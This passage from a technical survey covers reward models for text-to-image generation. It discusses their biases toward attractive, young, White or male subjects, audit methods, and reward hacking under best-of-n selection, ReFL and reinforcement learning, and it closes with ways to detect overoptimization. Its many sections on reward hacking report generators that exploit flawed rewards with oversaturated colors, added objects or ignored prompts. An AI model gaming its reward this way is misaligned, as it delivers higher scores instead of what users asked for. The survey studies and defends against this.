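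The same reward model can have both faults. Suppose a detailed heron gains 0.3 over a plain one for its looks but loses 0.4 because its extra content makes it less similar to the prompt, so it ends up 0.1 behind. Now suppose the prompt asks for a dull, blurred heron. An image that complies gains 0.5 over a pretty one for matching the prompt but loses 1.2 for its looks, so it ends up 0.7 behind.

The balance also differs between models. CLIP did well on the requests for flawed images but chose the detailed image over the user's favorite in only 53% of Ba and colleagues' pairs.

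### Expectations the prompt leaves unsaid

An image sometimes needs details that the prompt omits. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) give the example of a couple exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding, where people expect a sacred fire even if the prompt doesn't mention one. They collected 983 prompts about customs in ten countries and generated 3,637 images. Three people with the relevant cultural background rated each image.

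In 44% of the ratings, people gave the image less than full marks for matching the prompt. They identified a problem with something the prompt stated in about 68% of those ratings and with something it only implied in 49%, with some ratings including both. The overall rating correlated more strongly with prompt match (0.68) than with image quality (0.45). Nayak and colleagues contrast this with side-by-side comparisons such as those in Pick-a-Pic, where quality often dominates.

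On prompt match, UnifiedReward's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.31, while people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.38. The vision-language model that UnifiedReward was built on reached only 0.17 before it was trained on preferences and ratings. Training a model to judge images can therefore help it assess prompt match, although HPSv3 did worse than its presumed starting point in Su and colleagues' tests. Telling GPT-4o to consider unstated expectations raised its correlation only from 0.30 to 0.32.

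In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) trained a reward model on image pairs from *CulturalFrames* with the Bradley–Terry loss. A fixed instruction tells the model to consider family roles, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. In 83.5% of pairs, the model picked the image that people had rated higher, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 72.5% for GPT-4o and 68.0% for PickScore. Without the instruction at test time, its accuracy fell to 74.7%.

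The comparison favors the new model, because only that model trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. Chang and Chen also removed the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest human ratings. The test set was about 15% of the remaining 3,323 pairs, so the 83.5% has a margin of error of around 3 points. Some pairs also differ in things the prompt states, such as whether a church is visible, so this figure doesn't isolate unstated expectations.

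The changed-prompt test could help show whether a reward model scores an image higher because it matches the prompt or because of its warm light. Researchers could make two images of the same couple, one with a sacred fire and one without, and score both under "a Hindu wedding" and "a registry office wedding". If D were positive, the fire would add more to the reward under the Hindu wedding prompt. If D were near zero and the image with the fire scored higher under both prompts, the model would probably just be rewarding the warm light.

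## Testing for preferences nobody asked for

Scoring two images under two prompts cancels any part of the reward that depends on the image alone. To measure that part, researchers keep the prompt fixed, change a feature of the image that the prompt doesn't mention, and see how much the reward changes. For the prompt "a heron", they could score the same painting in cold light and in warm light. If warm light adds 0.4 to the reward on average, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the warm version a 60% chance of being preferred.

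### Changing only one feature

An image editor that warms the light may also sharpen the feathers, and then either change could explain a higher reward. Reward models for written answers have the same problem. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that a language model asked to change the sentiment of a text also tended to correct its typos, and they address this by editing the text twice.

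Suppose the heron in cold light scores 1.0, warm light adds 0.2, and the editor's sharpening adds 0.3. The warm version scores 1.5, so a single edit makes warm light look worth 0.5. Editing that version back to cold light produces a sharpened cold image, which scores 1.3. The effect of the light is then

1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2

because the editor has sharpened both images. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add the same amount to the reward whatever the light. If the editor sharpens images when it warms them and softens them when it cools them, the error remains.

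The main audits of image reward models don't edit twice. They rely on other controls, such as edits in opposite directions or real photographs.

### Attractive faces in a ranking task

Mannering and colleagues first studied the people who supply the rankings. They recruited 51 participants online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either "in terms of image fidelity/quality" or "in terms of your aesthetic preference", and then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. Participants thought all the faces were AI-generated until the researchers told them afterwards that half were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

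To keep generator errors out of the analysis, Mannering and colleagues compared only the two photographs in each set. For each participant, they calculated how much more attractive the person had found the higher-ranked photograph, averaged over all sets. People tended to rank the more attractive face higher under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic preference instruction (p = 0.0006). The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). Faces that people found trustworthy also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no clear difference.

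The effect of the wording is less certain than the effect of attractiveness. Each participant saw only one of the two instructions, so the test compares two small groups. It was also one-sided, because the researchers had predicted the direction of the effect. A two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The comparison assumes that the photographs were equally good. None carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but celebrity portraits can still differ in lighting, focus and retouching. A participant could rank a photograph higher for its flattering light and then rate the face as more attractive for the same reason. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings. Ratings from a separate group would have avoided this second problem.

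### A simulated leaderboard

Mannering and colleagues then used the participants' choices to simulate a contest between two "generators". One was a set of less attractive real faces, with an average rating of 34.1, and the other was a set of more attractive generated faces, with an average of 67.9. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces finished with an average Elo rating of 1562 and the real ones with 1438. This 124-point lead corresponds to winning about 67% of matches. The lead was 117 points among people who ranked by fidelity and 131 among those who ranked by aesthetic preference.

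In a second contest, the real faces were more attractive (63.5 to 53.7) but led by only 12 points. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead when both teams are equally attractive, enough to win 53% of matches. So participants seem to have barely penalized faces for being generated. An AI-image detector could usually tell the two kinds apart, but if people couldn't, attractiveness may have decided contests that were otherwise close, without having to outweigh an obvious difference in fidelity.

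The researchers chose the teams to make the attractiveness gap large, and they describe the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards, not a measurement of one. Many prompts on a real leaderboard don't ask for a face. The small standard error, 0.6 points, covers only variation from the random order of the matches, not from the choice of participants.

### Forty facial attributes

To test the reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 images of celebrity faces. They changed each of 40 attributes, such as pale skin, a hat or narrow eyes, four times per face, by a random amount in either direction, which gave 16,000 images. They scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly the reward rose with the strength of each edit.

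| Reward model | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest other attribute |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | Chubby, −0.58 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Young, 0.56 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Oval face, 0.47 |
| MPS | 0.49 | Pointy nose, 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes, −0.39 |

Attractiveness was the strongest correlate for four of the five preference models, though only narrowly for MPS. It was not among the top five attributes for CLIP or for the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates beauty without using the prompt. Since several of the preference models started from CLIP, the pattern probably comes from the preference training.

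The edit for "attractive" is the least specific of the 40. The editing model learned it from photographs that people had labeled attractive, and such faces also tend to be young and slim, with makeup. An edit that changes several liked features together could easily affect the reward more than an edit that changes one. The result therefore shows that the reward rises when these features change together, but not that attractiveness matters separately from youth or face shape. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may also change related attributes or image quality.

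Real photographs avoid the editing problem. HPSv3, the only one of the five with real photographs in its training data, gave scores that correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness labels in two collections of faces. In a regression on all 40 attributes of the celebrity portraits, "attractive" was also by far the most useful predictor of the score. But that correlation accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores, and better photographers may have taken the pictures of the more attractive people.

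The caption also matters. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, with a short caption that named the edited attribute, and with captions that a language model wrote for each image. The detailed captions tended to weaken the link with attractiveness, and for ImageReward they removed it.

### Why ImageReward might be different

Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward is less affected because its instructions put less weight on personal taste than the others do. They add that its labelers had to rate each image on several scales before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. In the user study, people who took longer showed a weaker preference for attractive faces, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

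This is plausible, but ImageReward also differs from the other four in its backbone and training data. The user study suggests that wording has only a modest effect, since asking about fidelity reduced the simulated Elo gap from 131 points to 117.

A better test would score the edited faces with the three versions of HPSv3 that Ma and colleagues trained, each on a single older dataset. This would remove the difference in backbone. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would still have to give similar groups of labelers differently worded instructions and train one reward model on each group's answers.

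### Asking for an unattractive face

A preference for attractive faces does the most obvious harm when the user asks for an unattractive one. Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted each image's starting noise over 20 steps to raise its HPS v2.1 score. A separate model then predicted each image's attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 across 5,000 images, while the average HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. For SDXL-Turbo, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

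The prompt included the word "unattractive" throughout, so HPS v2.1 could have given higher scores to images that matched it. Any such effect was too small to stop the reward from making the faces more attractive. Part of the rise in the attractiveness score may come from repairing distorted faces, because a model that learned attractiveness from photographs of real people may also score distorted faces low. But it would be strange for repairs alone to raise the score from 0.15 to 0.87 with "unattractive" in the prompt.

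Attractiveness also rose when the prompt asked for an attractive face or just a face. Across 300 images made from the three prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, according to a classifier. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Fine-tuning generators with HPS v2.1 or PickScore had similar effects.

### Correcting the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the preference from existing scores. Their aim is that the score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it. For other prompts they adjust the original score S using the predicted attractiveness A:

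Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

If β₀ is −2, for example, a face rated 0.9 loses 1.8 points and a face rated 0.3 loses 0.6, so the first face's lead shrinks by 1.2. The two β values minimize the loss

L = ‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ I(A; Ŝ)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one gives no information about the other. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

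The researchers made 10,000 face images with each of five generators, used 1,000 to fit the correction and tested it on the other 9,000. The correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. Across all five generators and the four most affected reward models, correlations of 0.07 to 0.35 fell to between −0.01 and 0.11.

These figures show that the correction changes the scores as the formula specifies, which is not surprising since it subtracts a multiple of A. Mannering and colleagues don't report how often the corrected scores agree with human choices. If distorted faces get low attractiveness ratings, the correction also restores some of the points they lost for the distortion.

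This correction wouldn't fix a leaderboard either, at least in this form. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so only the first term determines β₁, and that term is smallest when the average score stays the same. The researchers fit the correction separately for each generator, so each keeps roughly its old average, and one that makes more attractive faces would keep its lead. Fitting one pair of β values to images from all the generators would avoid this.

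### Race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether reward models also respond to the apparent race and gender of the people in an image. They began with occupation prompts that didn't mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". For each prompt, they searched for starting noise that made the generator draw a person of a particular race and gender, such as a Black woman. They then adjusted the noise to raise the reward and classified the person again by comparing the new image with photographs of people who had reported their own race and gender.

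On average, 89.2% of the images that had not shown a White person did so after optimization with HPS v2, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Images that already showed a White person nearly always continued to do so. When the researchers lowered the reward instead of raising it, the other groups were better preserved. The direction of the reward must therefore matter, and the shift is not simply the generators returning to their usual depiction of a doctor whenever the noise changes.

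So ImageReward, the exception on attractiveness, is not neutral on race. It also changed more than 39% of the women in these images into men, the opposite of what HPS v2.1 did to the faces in Mannering and colleagues' experiment. The different prompts may explain this, since a model may well associate "CEO" with men and "face" with young women.

With full-body prompts that specified gender, PickScore had the strongest sexualizing effect. Optimization raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The share of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

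In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues left the images alone and compared scores. They used three collections of matched pictures that show, as nearly as possible, the same scene with people of different races and genders. For each prompt they fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender)

The last term allows the effect of gender to differ between races. HPS v2 and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for descriptions such as "dishonest". A general preference for certain images would produce this pattern, whereas an effect of the prompt should reverse the order for negative descriptions. VQAScore showed such a reversal, ranking images of White people above those of Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

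Gender mattered most for occupations. The models tended to score men higher for jobs that mostly men do in the United States and women higher for jobs that mostly women do. The differences were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because those details made the occupation clearer. The matched pictures sometimes differ in earrings, facial hair or background too, so they don't isolate race or gender perfectly. Average ranks also don't measure the size of the difference, since a group can come first every time by a tiny margin.

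### Looking for the source in the labels

A reward model could pick up such preferences from its labelers, its backbone or the images it saw in training. Cai, Qiu and colleagues therefore examined the human choices themselves in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025). They took pairs from HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic in which one image shows a man and the other a woman, and sorted them by activity, such as baking or reading. In HPD v2, labelers chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, users chose the woman more often for 11 of 18.

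The second result is weak. If people had no preference and the activities were independent, at least 11 of 18 would lean toward women about 24% of the time, while at least 18 of 26 would lean toward men only about 4% of the time. Cai and colleagues also report that White people account for 43% of the preferences in HPD v2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, but that doesn't show a preference unless White people are less common among the rejected images.

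Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied how the LAION aesthetic predictor scores existing images. In a dataset of about 1.2 billion images, captions that mention women were more common than expected among the highest-scoring images, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common than expected. Without matched images, we can't tell whether the predictor responds to the people or to the kind of photograph they appear in. The study is better evidence about the effects of filtering by score, because a filter removes low-scoring images whatever the reason for their scores.

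### When the edit causes the effect

Editing an image can lower its score just by damaging the image. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026; a different Xu from ImageReward's lead author) tested this by lightening or darkening only the skin in 210 real photographs and 54 generated faces, then scoring every version under the prompt "a photo".

On the generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. On the real photographs, it scored the unedited version higher on average than versions with lightened or darkened skin. PickScore did the same. Xu then applied the same change in brightness to everything except the skin, and the penalty was about as large. An audit that had only lightened the skin could have mistaken that penalty for a preference for people with darker skin.

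Xu attributes the result on generated faces to differences in how the generator draws light and dark skin. That doesn't fully explain the result, since each edit changed only the skin within a single image. The generated faces may have been too bright to begin with, or the result may be specific to their three scenes. Either way, a preference measured on one set of images may not hold on another.

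For body shape, Xu stretched or narrowed the torso and found that the LAION predictor, PickScore and ImageReward gave lower scores to both changes. Scores fell as distortion increased and had almost no relation to body width. Xu concludes from this that a one-feature edit measures a preference only if nothing else changes, the edit leaves no visible damage, and a reliable measure confirms that the feature changed as intended. Edits for attractiveness probably fail the first condition. But these edits both raise and lower attractiveness, so damage that increased equally in both directions couldn't produce the correlations that Mannering and colleagues found.

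Most attention has gone to skin and faces, but reward models can also be tested for unrequested preferences in style and framing. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which trained generators to fill in missing parts of images, reports that PickScore gives higher scores to images with dim light, muted colors and simple compositions with few details. Xu also found that PickScore gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, a preference that people are unlikely to share when judging portraits.

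### An error or a reasonable default

Whether an unrequested preference is an error depends on what the makers want the score to measure. If they want fidelity, a picture of an attractive face should score no higher than an equally clear picture of a plain one. If they want to predict which image a user will choose, as Kirstain and colleagues did with PickScore, the preference may be correct. If most people who type "a portrait of a woman" picked the more attractive face, a reward model that ignored attractiveness would predict their choices less well.

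A reward model can correctly predict what most people prefer and still be a poor way to choose images. Suppose 60% of people prefer a heron in warm light, half of a generator's images have warm light, and the images are otherwise equally good. If the user sees only the highest-scoring of eight images, the light will be warm 255 times out of 256. The 40% who prefer cold light would almost never get it unless they asked. Guo and colleagues worry that people will eventually adjust their taste to such a model. They call this "reversed alignment".

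Most people may also not share the preferences of most labelers. Guo and colleagues note that 89% of the HPSv3 labelers were between 18 and 40. Taylor and colleagues trace the LAION predictor's training scores mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

Race raises a problem that better labels for single images can't solve. The prompt "photo of a doctor" doesn't specify race, so a doctor of any race fits it. The problem appears when nearly every doctor is White, or when a user wants a sharper version of a picture of a Black doctor and gets a different person. A reward model that scores images one at a time can't reward variety, because variety is a property of a set of images.

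Explicit requests are easier to judge, because someone who types "unattractive" has ruled out the default. The same standard would apply to framing, although none of these audits isolates viewpoint or distance. Close-ups may be a sensible default for "a heron", but not for "a heron from afar".

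## Optimizing images against the reward

Tests that edit images or change prompts reveal only the faults in a reward model that researchers think to look for. Optimizing images for the highest possible reward can also reveal unexpected faults, provided that people judge the results.

Optimizing images against the reward is the hardest test of a reward model because it finds images unlike those the labelers ranked. Suppose one in 200 of the herons a generator draws has a garish neon glow, and the reward model scores it above every ordinary image. A neon heron appears in only 1% of random pairs, so the mistake lowers held-out accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But if the user sees only the highest-scoring image from a batch, it will be a neon heron 4% of the time with batches of 8, 27% with batches of 64 and 92% with batches of 500. A generator trained on this reward could learn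 to draw only neon herons.

### Choosing the best of n images

Best-of-n selection is the mildest form of optimization because it leaves the generator unchanged and makes any image at most n times as common as before.

In 2023, Xu and colleagues had people rank images that three reward models had each picked from 64, along with images from the baseline generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Images | How often people preferred them to the baseline | Average ImageReward score |
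|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 0.11 |
| Best of 64 by HPS | 67.2% | 0.63 |
| Best of 64 by PickScore | 72.2% | 0.70 |
| Best of 64 by ImageReward | 73.3% | 1.34 |

People liked PickScore's selections almost as much as ImageReward's. But the average ImageReward score rose by 1.23 when ImageReward chose the images and by only 0.60 when PickScore did. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, images with those gains would beat the baseline about 77% and 65% of the time. This conversion is rough, because it uses averages and assumes that the scores are still in Bradley–Terry units. It suggests an advantage of 12 percentage points for ImageReward, while people's choices gave it an advantage of about one point.

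An image can get a high score because people would like it or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest-scoring image favors both. Suppose the images' appeal and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the best of 64 images then raises the average reward by about 3.3, but only half of that increase comes from appeal. If a developer selects images with PickScore instead of ImageReward, ImageReward's errors have less influence on the choice, so the ImageReward score rises less even if people like the images just as much. A developer who uses the same reward model to select and evaluate images will therefore overestimate the improvement and underrate the alternatives.

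*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025), which selected from 195 images, calls this kind of overfitting "verifier hacking". Selecting with a beauty predictor may favor prettier images that miss details of the prompt, while selecting with CLIP may favor images that match the prompt more closely but look worse.

A vision-language model can also choose among all n images at once. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, found that its choice depends on which other images are in the set. They showed each of five open models three good images, then added a fourth that the model considered worse than the top two. By trying up to fifty such additions, they could change the winner in 34% to 46% of sets. Fifty near-identical copies of one bad image changed it in only 9% to 18%.

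Their alternative, Swap-Pair, shows the model two images at a time, in both orders, and combines the answers. This nearly removed the problem and picked better images. On a benchmark with human ratings, Swap-Pair achieved 38% of the improvement possible from choosing by the ratings themselves, compared with 28% when the model saw all the images together. Choosing among eight images with Swap-Pair takes 56 model calls rather than one call.

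### Training through a late denoising step

Making 64 images for every request is expensive, so Xu and colleagues also developed Reward Feedback Learning, or ReFL, which changes the generator itself. One round of training works as follows:

1. The generator starts from noise and denoises it for a prompt, without storing the calculations needed for gradients.
2. At a randomly chosen step among the last ten of 40, it runs one step with gradients and predicts the finished picture directly from the result.
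3. The reward model scores the predicted picture, and a loss function turns the score into a number that falls as the reward rises.
4. Back-propagation carries the loss through the reward model and that one denoising step to find how each of the generator's weights affects the score. The training program then adjusts those weights and leaves the reward model unchanged.

The method uses late steps because early predictions are too blurred to judge. Up to about step 15, every image scored low on ImageReward, and the scores could generally separate good images from bad ones only after step 30. Training on the final step alone was very unstable. To slow overfitting, Xu and colleagues also kept training the generator on ordinary captioned images with its original loss.

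People preferred the ReFL-trained generator's images to the baseline's 58.4% of the time with ImageReward as the reward, 56.9% with PickScore and 52.9% with HPS. These gains are much smaller than those from picking the best of 64 images, but ReFL requires generating only one image per prompt.

Back-propagation gives the generator detailed information about how to raise the score, including through changes that people wouldn't consider improvements. Less direct training can also make images worse. Xu and colleagues tested RAFT, which generates ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, keeps the one from each set that ImageReward scores highest, and fine-tunes the generator on those images. RAFT can then repeat this with the new generator. People preferred the result to the baseline 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three. These figures show that repeated optimization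 made the images worse, but Xu and colleagues don't report the reward after each round, so it's unclear whether it kept rising.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so it also works with judges that answer in words. In DanceGRPO, the generator makes several images for the same prompt, with some randomness during denoising, and the reward model scores the finished images. Training then makes the denoising choices behind above-average images more likely and those behind below-average images less likely. The size of each change depends on the image's advantage:

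advantage = (reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of those rewards

Subtracting the average removes any offset that depends only on the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it can magnify differences that may be meaningless. If four heron images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If they score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284, their advantages are the same.

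*Pref-GRPO* (2025) identifies this amplification as a cause of reward hacking. When a generator was trained with HPS v2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colors became severely oversaturated. The paper proposes comparing the images in pairs and using each image's share of wins as its reward. However, these comparisons can add position bias. Chang and colleagues found that when a vision-language model was shown each pair in only one order, it chose the first image 62.5% of the time, so an image's reward depended partly on its place in the list.

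Ma and colleagues used DanceGRPO to compare ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and HPSv3. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 300 iterations with each and report that all four made the images look better. But the generator trained on HPS v2 tended to add meaningless accessories, objects that the prompt didn't mention, and decorative spots of light. The one trained on HPSv3 did this much less, and its colors and shadows looked more natural.

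HPSv3's developers made this comparison, which consists of example pictures without counts or a human vote. The same number of iterations may also produce different amounts of optimization, since one reward may be easier to raise than another. HPSv3 might show its own faults after longer training or with another generator.

Later work did find such faults. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained a system to choose a generator's sampling settings. For most settings, training on HPSv3 raised the win rate when HPSv3 judged the images but lowered it when Gemini did. In one example, HPSv3 scored a color image higher even though the prompt called for black and white. Kao and colleagues also show an image that scores high on HPSv3 but violates the prompt.

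### When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

Researchers rarely ask people to judge many stages of training, so most curves of reward hacking use other automatic scores in place of human judgment. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator only on the CLIP score and tracked HPS and another preference score, HP:

| Training step | CLIP | HPS | HP |
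|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Up to step 200, the CLIP score improved while the other scores barely fell. Between steps 300 and 400, it rose by only 0.7 points, while HP fell by more than three. Averages can also hide damage to particular images, so Ba and colleagues count how many images improve on every score. Even with their own training method, which used several rewards, only 17% of images improved on all four scores.

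In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hong, Kao and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards for about 3,000 steps. With HPS as the reward, HPS and beauty scores rose at first while measures of prompt adherence fell, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. The images had oversaturated colors. When the reward came from an object detector instead, the model produced simple scenes with the object in the center. That framing would work against a prompt for a tiny heron on a distant shore.

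All the rewards that Hong and colleagues tried also allowed distorted objects, duplicated limbs and merged bodies. To see why, they collected 202 pairs in which people judged one image sound and the other faulty. HPS scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, with ties counted as half. Combining HPS with the object detector made training more stable but didn't remove the faults, because neither reward reliably penalized them.

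A reward for one narrow skill can distort the whole image. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), generators trained to render text correctly filled more and more of the image with lettering, until variety and the rest of the scene collapsed. *GDRO* (2026) found through user studies and an automatic evaluator that image quality fell as training raised the reward. Some images received the maximum score for the task after losing most of their detail.

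The reward alone gives little sign of overoptimization. *DiT-Reward* describes a run in which the average reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 6 would mean that people prefer the new images 99.8% of the time. The labelers' choices can't support such an extreme prediction for images they never saw. The paper compares its generators before overoptimization becomes pronounced.

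Chang and colleagues provide one of the clearest comparisons with people. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 steps with HPS v2.1 as the reward, and separately with Swap-Pair, where an image's reward is the number of other images it beats. The table shows how often each measure preferred the trained generator's image to the original generator's:

| Measure | Trained on HPS v2.1 | Trained on Swap-Pair |
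|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 80.2% | 62.4% |
| PickScore | 63.1% | 57.8% |
| ImageReward | 59.1% | 61.9% |
| VQAScore | 48.6% | 52.6% |

Five people then compared images from the two trained generators on 300 prompts. They preferred the Swap-Pair version 58.1% of the time, with ties counted as half, although HPS v2.1 scored the other version much higher. PickScore also scored the other version higher, probably because it resembles HPS v2.1. ImageReward and VQAScore scored the Swap-Pair version higher, in line with the human preference.

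Training on HPS v2.1 didn't necessarily make the generator worse. People preferred the Swap-Pair version to the original 62.0% of the time. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds across these comparisons, they would prefer the HPS v2.1 version to the original about 54% of the time. That would still be an improvement, but much smaller than the 80.2% suggests.

A higher reward can also reflect a real improvement. In *Z-Reward* (2026), people preferred the optimized generator overall in blind comparisons on prompts kept out of training.

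### The Arena reward and its safeguards

Training a reward model on a very large set of preferences doesn't prevent hacking. Ban and colleagues trained one on Arena votes after removing careless voters and low-quality prompts. The roughly five million votes date from April 2025 to June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. When the researchers trained FLUX.2-dev on this reward alone, the reward kept rising, but quality, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash, soon leveled off and then declined. The images still looked good but increasingly left out things the prompt asked for. Training on PickScore alone also made the generator follow prompts less well.

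Ban and colleagues therefore added a faithfulness reward. For each of 10,000 training prompts, a language model wrote an average of 18 yes-or-no questions, and the reward is the share that a vision-language model answers "yes". Some questions depend on others and fail if those fail. For the heron prompt, one question might be whether there is a heron, and a dependent question might be whether the viewer sees it from below. An image of a flamingo seen from below would fail both.

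Optimizing for the faithfulness reward alone washed out detail, and combining it with the preference reward led the generator to add objects that made the request easier to recognize. One prompt asked for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. A constraint reward corrects this by scoring whether the image is free of unrequested additions. It applies only to prompts that a language model classifies as strict, such as "top down pixel trader space ship with no background". When Ban and colleagues applied it to every prompt, it also removed harmless background detail.

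To find the remaining faults, they examined 205 failures of the trained generator and found two recurring kinds. The generator added garbled text, and it drifted toward photographic images when the prompt asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. They built a detector for each. The style detector compares the trained generator's image with one from the original generator, because style drift is hard to detect from a single image.

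A detector can only cancel a positive preference reward. An image with garbled text and a preference reward of 1.5 gets 0 instead, while one with −0.7 keeps its −0.7. Avoiding the fault earns nothing, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. The table shows how often two AI judges preferred each trained generator to the original:

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
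|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| All four, including detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the generators with and without detectors | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The detectors made little difference to the overall win rate. But the generators trained with and without them failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best result. How the rewards were combined mattered more. When Gemini judged the images, applying the constraints to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%. Giving images extra reward for passing the detectors, instead of only canceling reward when they failed, lowered it from 63.5% to 52.6%.

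Training the preference model on more votes also raised the win rate, though with diminishing returns. With the preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards, the win rate was 53.7% for about 10,000 votes, 60.7% for 100,000, 61.1% for 500,000 and 64.2% for the full collection.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Ban and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the best of five checkpoints and to report its results. On 791 other prompts, the averaged generator won 60.1% of the time. They also trained each version only once.

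The human results come from blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 rating points, about 57 of them from training with the first three rewards. The other 12 came after adding the detectors and averaging, and are within the margin of error. The rating of a second generator, Ideogram 4, rose from 1204 to 1223.5, which corresponds to a win rate of about 53% against the original. Gemini's earlier estimate of that win rate was 55%, and GPT-5.4's was 62%.

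People voted only on versions trained with several rewards, so the evidence that preference-only training fails comes from two AI judges. Gemini rated the version trained only on the Arena reward about equal to the original, while GPT-5.4 rated it clearly worse.

### Checking for reward hacking during training

Developers can check for reward hacking with a second reward model and a panel of people, neither of which is used in the optimization. The second model should have different training data and a different backbone, because similar models can make the same mistakes. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, PickScore would have been a poor check on HPS v2.1.

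The test prompts should include distant views, unusual angles, nonphotographic styles and deliberately plain pictures, because a general preference for attractive images is most likely to override these requests. Developers should then save results at several strengths of optimization, such as the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256 images, or checkpoints after 50, 100, 200 and 400 training steps. At each strength, they can record color saturation, the variety among images for the same prompt, and both rewards.

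The panel should compare each checkpoint with the one before it, without knowing which is which, and judge overall preference separately from prompt adherence. This takes fewer votes than comparing each checkpoint with the original generator. If the win rate against the original falls from 60% to 55%, the drop equals two standard errors only with about 780 comparisons per checkpoint. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the earlier checkpoint about 55% of the time in a direct comparison, and about 400 comparisons would show that preference with the same certainty.

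Training should stop when the panel prefers the earlier checkpoint even though the reward has risen. The developer should then return to that checkpoint, because Ba and colleagues found that training is hard to rescue once hacking is well under way. A fall in the second reward is a reason to ask the panel sooner, but it doesn't prove that the images are worse. If the panel shows no clear preference, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice.

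The chosen checkpoint still needs to be compared with the original generator on new prompts, since the best of several noisy results is partly due to luck. Images that the reward model scored highly but human voters rejected are useful as new training comparisons for the model, because the original labelers probably saw few like them.
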